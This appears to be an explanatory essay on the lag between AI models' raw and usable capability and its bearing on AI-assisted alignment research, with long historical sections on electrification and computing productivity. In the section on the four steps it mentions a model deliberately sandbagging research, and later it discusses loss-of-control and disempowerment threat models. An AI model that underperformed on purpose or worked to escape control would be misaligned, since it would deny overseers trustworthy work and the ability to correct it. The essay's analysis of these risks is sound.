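# Will usable AI capability lag behind raw capability, and what would that mean for AI-assisted alignment research?

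## What raw and usable capability mean, and which safety plans depend on the difference

An AI model can often do more than its users get out of it. They may not know how to ask, they may lack tools the model needs, or they may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. How long this gap lasts matters to economists predicting AI's effect on productivity. It also matters for AI safety, because AI companies plan to hand much of their alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) to AI systems, and they need the results before those systems become too capable to control.

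Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a small example. Jan Leike, who heads a team there, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, have passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. At the start of 2025, people still wrote most of the team's research code by hand. A year later, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard jobs such as evaluations with little help, and read most of the transcripts of model behavior. For brainstorming, Leike reports only the passing grade and does not say that Claude came up with the team's projects. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a demonstration in which Claude agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, but it also quotes an employee saying that everyday work was still roughly humans having the ideas and models carrying them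 out.

So more than a year after a Claude model passed the test, people were still doing most of the work that the test was about. The model may already have had the ability in early 2025, and the team had not found a way to use it. Or an interview may be much easier than the job, and the model did not have the ability yet. An outsider cannot tell which, and the same is true of most cases where a model does well on a test but little useful work follows.

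### Definitions

The *raw capability* of a model, also called its latent capability, is the best performance the trained model could give on a task with the best prompting, tools and further training. *Elicited capability* is the performance that a given team's methods obtain from the model. *Usable capability* is the part of elicited capability whose output people can check, trust and build into their work. If a model writes a correct proof that nobody can follow, the team has elicited the proof but cannot use it until a person or a proof-checking program confirms that it is right.

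For any one task, raw ≥ elicited ≥ usable capability. Raw capability depends only on the model, while elicited and usable capability also depend on the team using it, so two teams with the same model can get very different amounts of help from it.

The *elicitation gap* is raw capability minus elicited capability at one moment, measured in the task's units, such as the share of problems solved. The *lag* is the time from when a model has a raw capability to when a given group gets productive work from it. A small gap can persist for years, while the lag can be short even when the gap is large, if somebody finds the right method within weeks.

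Nobody can measure raw capability directly. A team that tries fifty prompts and reports the best result has found only a lower bound, which a better prompt may later raise. Researchers therefore tend to learn how large an elicitation gap was only after someone has narrowed it. The phrase "further training" in the definition is also a problem, because enough training can teach a model new abilities. The definition makes sense only when the extra training is small compared with the training that produced the model.

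OpenAI's reasoning models are close to that boundary. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow gave the first results that made his team confident it could scale up the training of such models. He describes the training as unlocking pretrained models' existing ability to form their own chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning written before an answer). OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Whether the year or so in between counts as lag depends on how much of the ability the pretrained models already had and how much the new training added, which Pachocki's account does not settle.

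### Four steps from a trained model to finished research

Before a model's ability can turn into finished research, people have to find the prompts, tools and training that bring it out. They also have to check the output, reorganise their work around the model, and obtain the necessary compute and access. Any of these steps can cause delay.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers why developers might fail to get alignment research at the level of top human experts from AI systems that are capable of it. One reason is that alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback. Developers may also not do the tedious work of fitting a model to a particular job, a shortage he calls "shlep-scarcity". More alarmingly, the model might hold back good research on purpose, which he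 calls sandbagging. In that case, better prompts might not help much.

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. The company attributes this to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If checking used to take a quarter of a project's time and gets no faster, the project can go at most four times as fast, however quickly a model does the rest. People also have to step in during the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its agents' successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work involved at least one human intervention.

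People can at least run code to see whether it fails, but on a *hard-to-verify task* they cannot easily and reliably tell good output from bad. Much of research is like this. Leike reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve performance on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, without much progress. He counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks, but he does not think the difficulty blocks the plan, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment.

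Even output that people trust may pile up faster than they can use it. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. An organization can face a similar delay within weeks. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and patching flaws replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Anthropic's staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

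Compute and access depend partly on money and partly on permission. OpenAI expects compute to matter more for research as other bottlenecks ease. Anthropic's staff could work with Mythos Preview before its release, while safety researchers elsewhere had to wait. Access can tighten for insiders too. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. If more capable models bring tighter restrictions, this part of the lag could grow as raw capability rises.

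The steps depend on each other. Developers train models partly on judgments of the models' output, so a team that checks output badly will also elicit capability badly. A team without processors cannot run the experiments needed to learn which training works.

### The plans that count on AI labor

In 2022 Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers aim for a "minimum viable product" rather than try to solve the entire alignment problem themselves. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, which would then help to align more capable systems. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, he argued, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best from a hundred or a million AI-generated proposals.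 The plan therefore depends on checking being easy and reliable. Leike also saw a drawback in the day-to-day similarity between experimental alignment research and other machine-learning research. By the time a system could contribute much to alignment, AI might already be automating the work of making models more capable. Carlsmith has since adopted the term but defines it more strictly. He uses "alignment MVP" to mean AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

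OpenAI made a version of the idea into a company program in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, whose goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then use large amounts of compute to multiply that researcher's efforts. To align the researcher in the first place, the team meant to

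- develop a training method that scales, with AI systems helping people to evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge;
- validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behavior and for problems in the model's internals;
- test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its methods caught them.

OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the compute that the company had secured up to then.

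The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its remaining members, who had numbered about 25. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). But half a dozen people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. One said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 percent. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly at the time that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish an experiment in December 2023 on having a weaker model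 control a stronger one.

Superalignment is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the program ended before anyone had built the automated researcher it was aiming for. It is better evidence about compute and access, because the team did not get what it needed even after a public promise from the company's leadership.

OpenAI has kept the team's aim after the team's end, and now says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human input. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company treats alignment as one use of the same system,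 reasoning that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. Unlike the 2023 plan, the announcement reserves no fixed share of compute for alignment, so later decisions will determine how much of the new labor goes there. OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. One reason it might not is that, as Pachocki notes, current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

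Leike moved to Anthropic and still pursues the idea. He now describes his team's job as building a model that is as good as its members at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects people to be able to follow a human-level model's research in their own field. If models lack research taste, he thinks that automating the engineering alone would still let his colleagues do far more. Anthropic began *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) by asking whether models that already help to develop their successors can give alignment researchers the same uplift, meaning the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a team's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation brings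 aligned AI any closer. Anthropic has also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, in part so that alignment research can keep up.

### Two feedback loops

All these plans use the same kind of labor in two ways. Carlsmith describes these as two feedback loops in a companion essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". In the *AI capability feedback loop*, people and AI systems do capabilities research, which makes AI more able or cheaper to run, and the improved systems then do more and better capabilities research. In the *AI safety feedback loop*, developers have AI systems that they can use safely work on alignment research, better evaluation of risks, and society's ability to hold back development when necessary. Progress on these makes it safe to use more capable systems, which can do more of the same work.

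Carlsmith uses "capability frontier" for the most capable systems in existence and "safety range" for the range of capability that people know how to make safe. If *C(t)* is the frontier at time *t* and *S(t)* is the upper end of the safety range, the requirement is that *C(t)* ≤ *S(t)* at every moment. The safety loop can meet this requirement by raising *S* fast enough or by strengthening the institutions that hold *C* back. If AI labor multiplies the pace of capabilities research while alignment research is still limited by a small number of slow humans, *C* soon overtakes *S* unless somebody restrains *C*. Carlsmith allows that alignment might be easy enough to solve with a little human labor, but he does not want to rely on that.

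Let *L*ₛ be the lag for safety research, *L*꜀ the lag for capabilities research, and *L*ₛ − *L*꜀ the *differential lag*. Suppose that capabilities researchers get productive work from a new ability after four months and safety researchers after ten. For the six months in between, AI labor uses the ability to raise *C*, while *S* rises without it. If both groups needed ten months, the differential lag would be zero, both loops would start late, and human researchers would have gained some time. A long lag is therefore not bad for safety in itself, and its effect on the plans depends a good deal on whether the two kinds of research share it.

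The levels of raw and usable capability also matter, not only the difference between them. The harm a hostile model could do depends largely on its raw capability, because it does not need people to find the right prompt or trust its output. A model's contribution to safety depends on its usable capability. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. If he is right, then for some period before such a disaster, somebody would probably have had an AI that could do this research but would not have gotten the research out of it.

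He hopes for what he calls a sweet spot, a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but still unable, given people's precautions, to disempower humanity. This period may not exist, or progress may carry developers through it too quickly for it to matter. Developers may also have enough time but fail to elicit the abilities they need. Any lag uses up some of the period, even if it delays capabilities research equally, unless developers slow down during that period.

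Some people think AI labor will remain unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until humans have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. By Carlsmith's account, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, goes further and thinks that progress will itself require enhanced human researchers and probably a long pause in AI development. On these views, better prompting or faster checking would not make the plans work. Carlsmith thinks the existing objections are too weak to justify giving up on AI labor before anyone has seriously tried it, though he also wants restraint on capabilities.

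The differential lag may also vary across alignment research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) points out that running alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, which would suggest a small differential lag for that work. He adds that theoretical work gives an AI system little reliable signal of progress.

Whether the plans can work as intended therefore depends on how long it takes people to get productive work from an ability once a model has it, and on whether that lag is longer for safety research than for capabilities research.

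## Electricity and computing: how long productive use took, and why

Economists class electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Both spread for decades before they clearly raised productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator), published in 1990, the economic historian Paul David argued that the slow start of electric power could explain why computers had so far done little for the economy. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and the first central power stations opened within three years. But by David's figures, only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. In History News Network's retelling of the argument, *It took decades for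 the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

Economists disagree about how far these cases apply to AI. But the records are good enough to show what factory owners and office managers had to change before the new technology raised productivity.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

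In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these *line shafts* to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs this system from engineering journals of the time. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and estimates from the period put the power used by the shafting alone at between a third and three quarters of the engine's output. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work called for. Because one engine drove all the machines, owners built multistory factories around it and ran belts through holes in the ceilings, which also let fire spread.

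The first factories to drive their machinery with electricity replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, electric motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This arrangement was useful for mills some distance from their water power, and for small workshops, because small steam engines were inefficient. In large plants, steam was still cheaper.

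Even where electricity saved energy, it did little to reduce total costs, because fuel or purchased power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of producing a unit of output.

The next step was *group drive*. Engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group a short line shaft with its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, an early example, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Workers could shut down one department while another ran, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Factories typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal, saving less than 1 percent of production costs. The indirect gains were larger. The short shafts could point in any direction, so a bicycle maker in Middletown, Connecticut, could build a factory in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings, and other firms could bring related operations together in one department.

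With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. This usually cost more to install than group drive. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be sized for their average load. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's peak, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times as high. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Without overhead belts, they could install travelling cranes and better lighting. Machines also ran at steadier speeds, and owners could expand the factory without rehanging the shafts.

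In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the shafts. These estimates came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and nobody had compared their factories with similar ones that kept their shafts. Still, even a 5 percent gain in output would have been worth far more than all the coal that group drive saved.

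Much of the gain came from new factory buildings, so an owner who only put a motor in the basement of a four-story mill missed that part of the gain. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let firms build single-story factories in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. Materials spent less time waiting or travelling backwards, so the same machines and workers produced more goods in a day. The buildings were also cheaper because the walls and roof no longer had to support heavy shafting.

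### When the gains came

Devine and David and Wright both rely on the economist John Kendrick's estimates of American productivity. The figures for manufacturing show how late the gains arrived:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
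| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled. Output per hour rose by only 12 percent in that period, but over the next decade it rose by 72 percent. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital combined) had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

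David has sometimes said the 50 percent mark was reached in the 1920s, while in the table it falls just before 1919. The difference matters little, because the more important change, from group to unit drive, came mostly during the 1920s. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on that change, so Devine infers its timing from engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

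Simple arithmetic also suggests that productivity grows fastest after adoption passes the halfway point. Suppose a new method cuts unit costs by a fraction *c*, and a share *D* of production uses it. Average unit cost is then 1 − *cD*, and productivity grows at the rate *c* × (the yearly increase in *D*) ÷ (1 − *cD*). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, *D* rises fastest at 50 percent, and the shrinking denominator moves the peak in productivity growth slightly later. With a cost saving of 25 percent, the peak comes when about 54 percent of production has switched. So even without any learning or redesign, productivity statistics would show little gain in the early years of a useful technology.

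The labor market also changed in the 1920s. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. Relative to prices, industrial wages rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to both electrification and these labor market changes, but do not say how much each contributed.

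David and Wright do have evidence that electrification contributed. Output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that had electrified more. If employers had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen in the industries where output per worker rose most. Productivity also grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Such widespread gains fit a common cause like electrification better than a series of separate inventions, although higher wages were also common to most of manufacturing.

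### What held factories back

The old steam plants still worked, so an owner who had already paid for one had to compare the full cost of a new building with only the running cost of the old one. For many years, keeping the old plant was cheaper. David and Wright think this accounts for much of the slow adoption before the 1920s. Electric utilities found it easier to sell to firms building new factories than to firms that already generated their own power. Adding motors to an existing plant cost less than building a new one, but it kept the old layout and most of its disadvantages. A shoe factory in Maine still had a motor turning its line shafts in 1962. The high investment of the 1920s helped because many firms then had new buildings to design.

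Electricity also had to become cheap. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year for a decade and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At these rates, the price in 1920 was about a fifth of its 1892 level, and most of the fall came after 1902. Prices fell because of steam turbines, larger networks, and legal changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns and helped them raise capital. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Ten years later utilities supplied 57 percent, and small firms that could never have afforded a generator could buy electricity.

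Suitable machines and people who knew how to use them were scarce too. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their range to take individual motors, but an engineer named Duncan complained that industry needed machine tools completely redesigned around the motor. A textbook from 1928 describes such redesign as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and sturdy, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less once factories began to use more specialized machines that each ran at a narrow range of speeds.

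Utilities learned that they had to do more than sell power. Converting to unit drive did not automatically make a firm more productive, so in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was already recommending a separate motor for each group of machines (group drive), and by 1895 some engineers held what a colleague called the extreme view that every tool should have its own (unit drive). Most factory owners at the time saw electricity as a way to bring power to the building and gave little thought to how they could use it inside. Yet engineers debated group and unit drive in public for thirty years, and as late as 1926 a General Electric engineer defended group drive for many uses. Ignorance of these options can therefore explain slow adoption in the 1890s better than in the 1910s.

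Nobody has worked out how many years each cause contributed, and the causes reinforced each other. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes for factories that lacked cheap power, and factory owners had less reason to rebuild before the redesigned lathes were available.

The usual figure of forty years also depends on the starting date. Edison's customers in 1882 could not have built a 1920s factory, because reliable motors of more than one horsepower arrived only in 1885 and the alternating-current motor went on sale in 1892. By David's account, the main technical components of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903. If we count from then, the lag in American factories was closer to twenty years. Much of what looks like slow adoption in the first twenty years was time spent developing the technology.

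### Britain caught up quickly and gained less

Britain was late to set up a national electricity supply. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. But by the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright see this as the advantage of a follower, which can adopt a finished technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

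Manufacturing productivity followed a similar pattern in Britain. Total factor productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year before the First World War and by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937. The capital needed per unit of output fell in every group of manufacturing industries. As in the United States, electrification could explain the changes across all of them.

But the British gains were much smaller than the American ones, even though real wages had jumped in both countries. David and Wright point to American managers' longer experience with expensive labor, and to schools. The new factories needed workers who could read instructions, learn a series of routines and perform them reliably, and American high schools were producing many more such workers. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. The comparison is rough, since British industry also suffered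 in the 1920s from an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets, but it suggests that a country can install a technology as widely as its rival and still get less from it.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists named the puzzle after him. Total factor productivity in the American economy grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989, while businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

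Measurement error probably explained part of the productivity slowdown, but it was too small to explain all of it. If official figures overstate inflation, they understate growth in output, and therefore in productivity. David tests several versions of this explanation. A government commission had found that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Even if the whole error had appeared only after 1966, which is unlikely, correcting for it would leave a slowdown of at least 0.3 points out of the original 1.4. Services and other industries whose output is hard to measure had grown from about half of private output to 60 percent, but this shift explained less than 12 percent of the slowdown in output per hour. New products were a more promising explanation, because statisticians add them to price indexes only after their prices have fallen a long way. In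 supermarkets, the share of products that were new may have risen from 9 to 46 percent between 1975 and 1992, but nobody had calculated how this affected the national figures.

Another answer was that there were still too few computers to matter. Computers provided about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and nearly 14 percent by 1990. David compares computing in the late 1980s with the electrification of American factories around 1900, when it had hardly begun.

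He also thinks the personal computer was badly suited to raising productivity in the tasks people used it for. In the 1970s manufacturers had sold machines designed for particular jobs, such as word processors for producing contracts and insurance forms. Cheap general-purpose computers displaced them in the 1980s. Office workers could produce handsome reports and slides, but their organizations mostly kept the same routines. With training and support included, each machine could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Many firms used their new computers largely as terminals for the old mainframe, much as factories had earlier connected electric motors to the old shafts.

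Productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put growth in American total factor productivity at 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, falling to 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. The surge in manufacturing productivity growth during electrification also slowed after ten years, to about 2 percent a year, still well above the rate before the war.

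It is less clear that the recovery came from using computers. The economist Kevin Stiroh had found in 1998 that productivity grew much faster in the industries that made computers than in those that used them. Part of the difference comes from how statisticians treat quality. When a computer becomes twice as fast at the same price, they count it as a large fall in price, so the computer industry appears to produce much more. For a bank that buys the computer, the same adjustment increases the measured amount of equipment it uses, but does not by itself raise its total factor productivity. David observes that the computer industry's growing weight was lifting the figures for manufacturing as a whole. Higher productivity in making computers is a real gain, but it is not evidence that office managers had learned to use them. On this evidence, productivity growth seems to have been more concentrated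 in particular industries in the 1990s than in the 1920s.

Studies of individual firms give better evidence on that point. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that large companies with more computers earned surprisingly high returns on them. Some of this was to be expected, since computers lose about 20 percent of their value every year and have to earn a lot to be worth buying. Later studies found that computer-intensive firms also tended to have better-educated workers, run training programs and reorganize their work. Once researchers took these differences into account, most of the excess return disappeared, and a study of French manufacturers that adjusted for workforce quality found the same. Apparently the firms had been earning a return on training and reorganization that nobody had recorded as investment. But these are correlations, and well-managed firms may buy more computers, train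 their workers better and earn more for reasons that have little to do with combining computers with training and reorganization.

### The productivity J-curve

Accountants record a firm's new computer as an asset, but when the firm spends a year teaching its staff to use the computer and redesigning its procedures, they record only wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues build their theory on this difference. Employees who are redesigning the ordering system are not filling orders, so measured output falls relative to hours worked, although the firm is producing something valuable. Some years later, the new system helps the firm fill more orders. Because the accounts don't include the system as capital, statisticians attribute the extra output to higher productivity. Measured productivity therefore runs first below true productivity and then above it, and the error plotted over time is shaped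 like a J.

In a simplified notation, the relation for growth rates is

measured growth − true growth = *u* × *v* × (*k* − *i*).

Here *v* is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and *u* is the dollars of unmeasured investment that accompany each measured dollar. The stock of this capital grows at rate *k*, and new investment in it grows at rate *i*. The relation assumes that measured and unmeasured investment grow at the same rate.

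Suppose firms spend 1 percent of output on new machines and five times as much on training and redesign, so *u* × *v* is 5 percent. In an early year, investment grows by 30 percent and the stock by 10 percent. The error is 0.05 × (10 − 30), or −1 percentage point, so true productivity growth of 2 percent is measured as 1 percent. Years later, investment is growing by only 2 percent and the stock by 8 percent. The error is then +0.3 percentage points, and the same true growth is measured as 2.3 percent. Once both grow at the same rate, the error is zero, even if firms still spend heavily on training.

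Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate *u* from stock market values. If a firm's accounts showed everything it owned, an extra dollar of computers should add about a dollar to its market value. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that it added about 12 dollars, presumably because investors were also valuing the training and new procedures that came with the computers. The standard error was 4 dollars, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 dollars. The method also assumes that investors price such firms correctly.

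The size of the correction depends heavily on this number. The correction is almost zero for research and development, on which firms have long spent at a steady rate. It is large for software, but the researchers had no comparable data on firms' software, so they applied a multiplier of 10, guided by the earlier estimate. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) conclude in the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure, after adjusting for investment related to computer hardware and software.

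The J-curve does not explain why growth slowed again after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' revised estimates put the gap between corrected and official productivity at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, and it widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from then to 2017. Measured annual growth had slowed by 1.23 points. The correction also raises growth in the years of faster growth before 2004, and in the 2018 draft this made the slowdown slightly larger.

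The J-curve is a theory about measured productivity, and true productivity need not fall at all in the model. It can fall, however, when new equipment disrupts production. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data that show such disruptions among early industrial users of AI, followed by improvement at most firms. A dip in the statistics does not prove that a recovery is coming, because firms that waste money on a useless technology will also have low productivity. David expects some of the spending in any such transition to go to approaches that fail. The stock-market test helps somewhat to distinguish these cases, as long as investors have not misjudged the technology too.

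### Is the dynamo a fair comparison?

Some economists objected that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had. David agrees on one measure. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 percent, and computers' share of equipment services made the same rise in about 18. He thinks the better comparison is with the motors that drove individual machines and tools, because these raised productivity most. Their capacity grew by 26.2 percent a year relative to all factory power from 1899 to 1914, while the computer share grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. This match is weaker evidence than the close figures suggest, because David chose which motors and years to compare and extrapolated the last five years of the computer series.

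Jack Triplett, an economist who specialized in price measurement, argued that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that electricity's timetable was a poor guide to computing's. David replied with estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel, in which the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electricity had fallen by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948, and faster than that in the 1910s. Triplett thought that Sichel's figure understated the fall for computers. David thought that figures based on processor speed overstated it, because larger operating systems used up much of the extra speed and programs gained features that most people never used, so what users could do with computers improved more slowly than the computers themselves.

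David's more basic reply is that the length of a transition depends on how hard it is to change everything else in production that the new technology affects, not on price. A cheaper computer therefore does little for a firm that has yet to reorganize. This is plausible for offices in the 1980s, but it is hard to square with his own history of factories. He and Wright write that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914, when power rates fell substantially. If cheaper power led firms to rebuild their factories sooner, a steeper fall in price could shorten a later transition, and Triplett's objection still has some force.

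David draws only a limited conclusion from the parallel. He thinks it was fair to say in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But he denies that the history of the dynamo could show how long the rest of the transition would take, or that a surge in productivity was inevitable.

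## Whether past delays are a guide to AI, and to AI laboratories

David chose the dynamo as a parallel because its benefits came late, so it cannot show how often new technologies are slow to bring benefits. Economists have since estimated how fast dozens of technologies spread, including many whose history nobody found puzzling.

### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships and telegraphs to personal computers and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

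They inferred these dates from the way each country's use of a technology grew. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, their model has the form

log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* × ln(*t* − *v* − *D*),

where *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term makes use grow quickly at first and more slowly later. It adds *c*/10 to the yearly growth rate ten years after the technology arrives, but only *c*/50 after fifty years. If growth is fast and slowing sharply, the model infers that the technology arrived recently. For steam and motor ships, it dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

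The method often fails. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but they threw out almost a third because the model put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Among the estimates they kept, the average lag was 47 years, above the median of 35 because some lags were very long.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average lag at 41 years, but it varies greatly:

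| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn's draft found that the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each later decade of invention, at nearly the same rate before and after 1950. This trend cannot continue for long, because starting from the personal computer's 14 years, the lag would reach zero for a technology invented in about 2006.

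Solar power and electric cars do not fit the trend. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* partly attributes such differences to infrastructure. Electric cars need charging stations, while language models use the existing internet. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, long before panels were cheap. If they dated language models from 2017, when researchers published the transformer design that ChatGPT uses, the lag would be five years instead of a few days.

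These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. Productive use can come much later, as it did with electricity in American factories. Comin and Mestieri separate arrival from intensity of use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). In the formula above, a late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. The internet reached the average country in six years, but Fink and colleagues' estimates imply that developing economies use it only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

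Even intensity is a poor guide to productivity, because it is generally measured by the amount of equipment or output, such as computers or kilowatt-hours. For 4G, it is the number of people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone. So the data are good evidence that technologies now arrive sooner, but provide hardly any evidence on whether people then learn to use them productively faster.

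### Slow cases and fast ones

Two or three famous technologies also make a poor sample. A historian looking for a parallel to the computer would have picked a slow one even if half of all important inventions had paid off within five years. Comin and Hobijn's larger sample has a different bias, because it contains only technologies that became important and so leaves out inventions that people are still waiting to benefit from. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman mentions virtual reality and 3D printers as heavily promoted technologies that have more or less fizzled so far.

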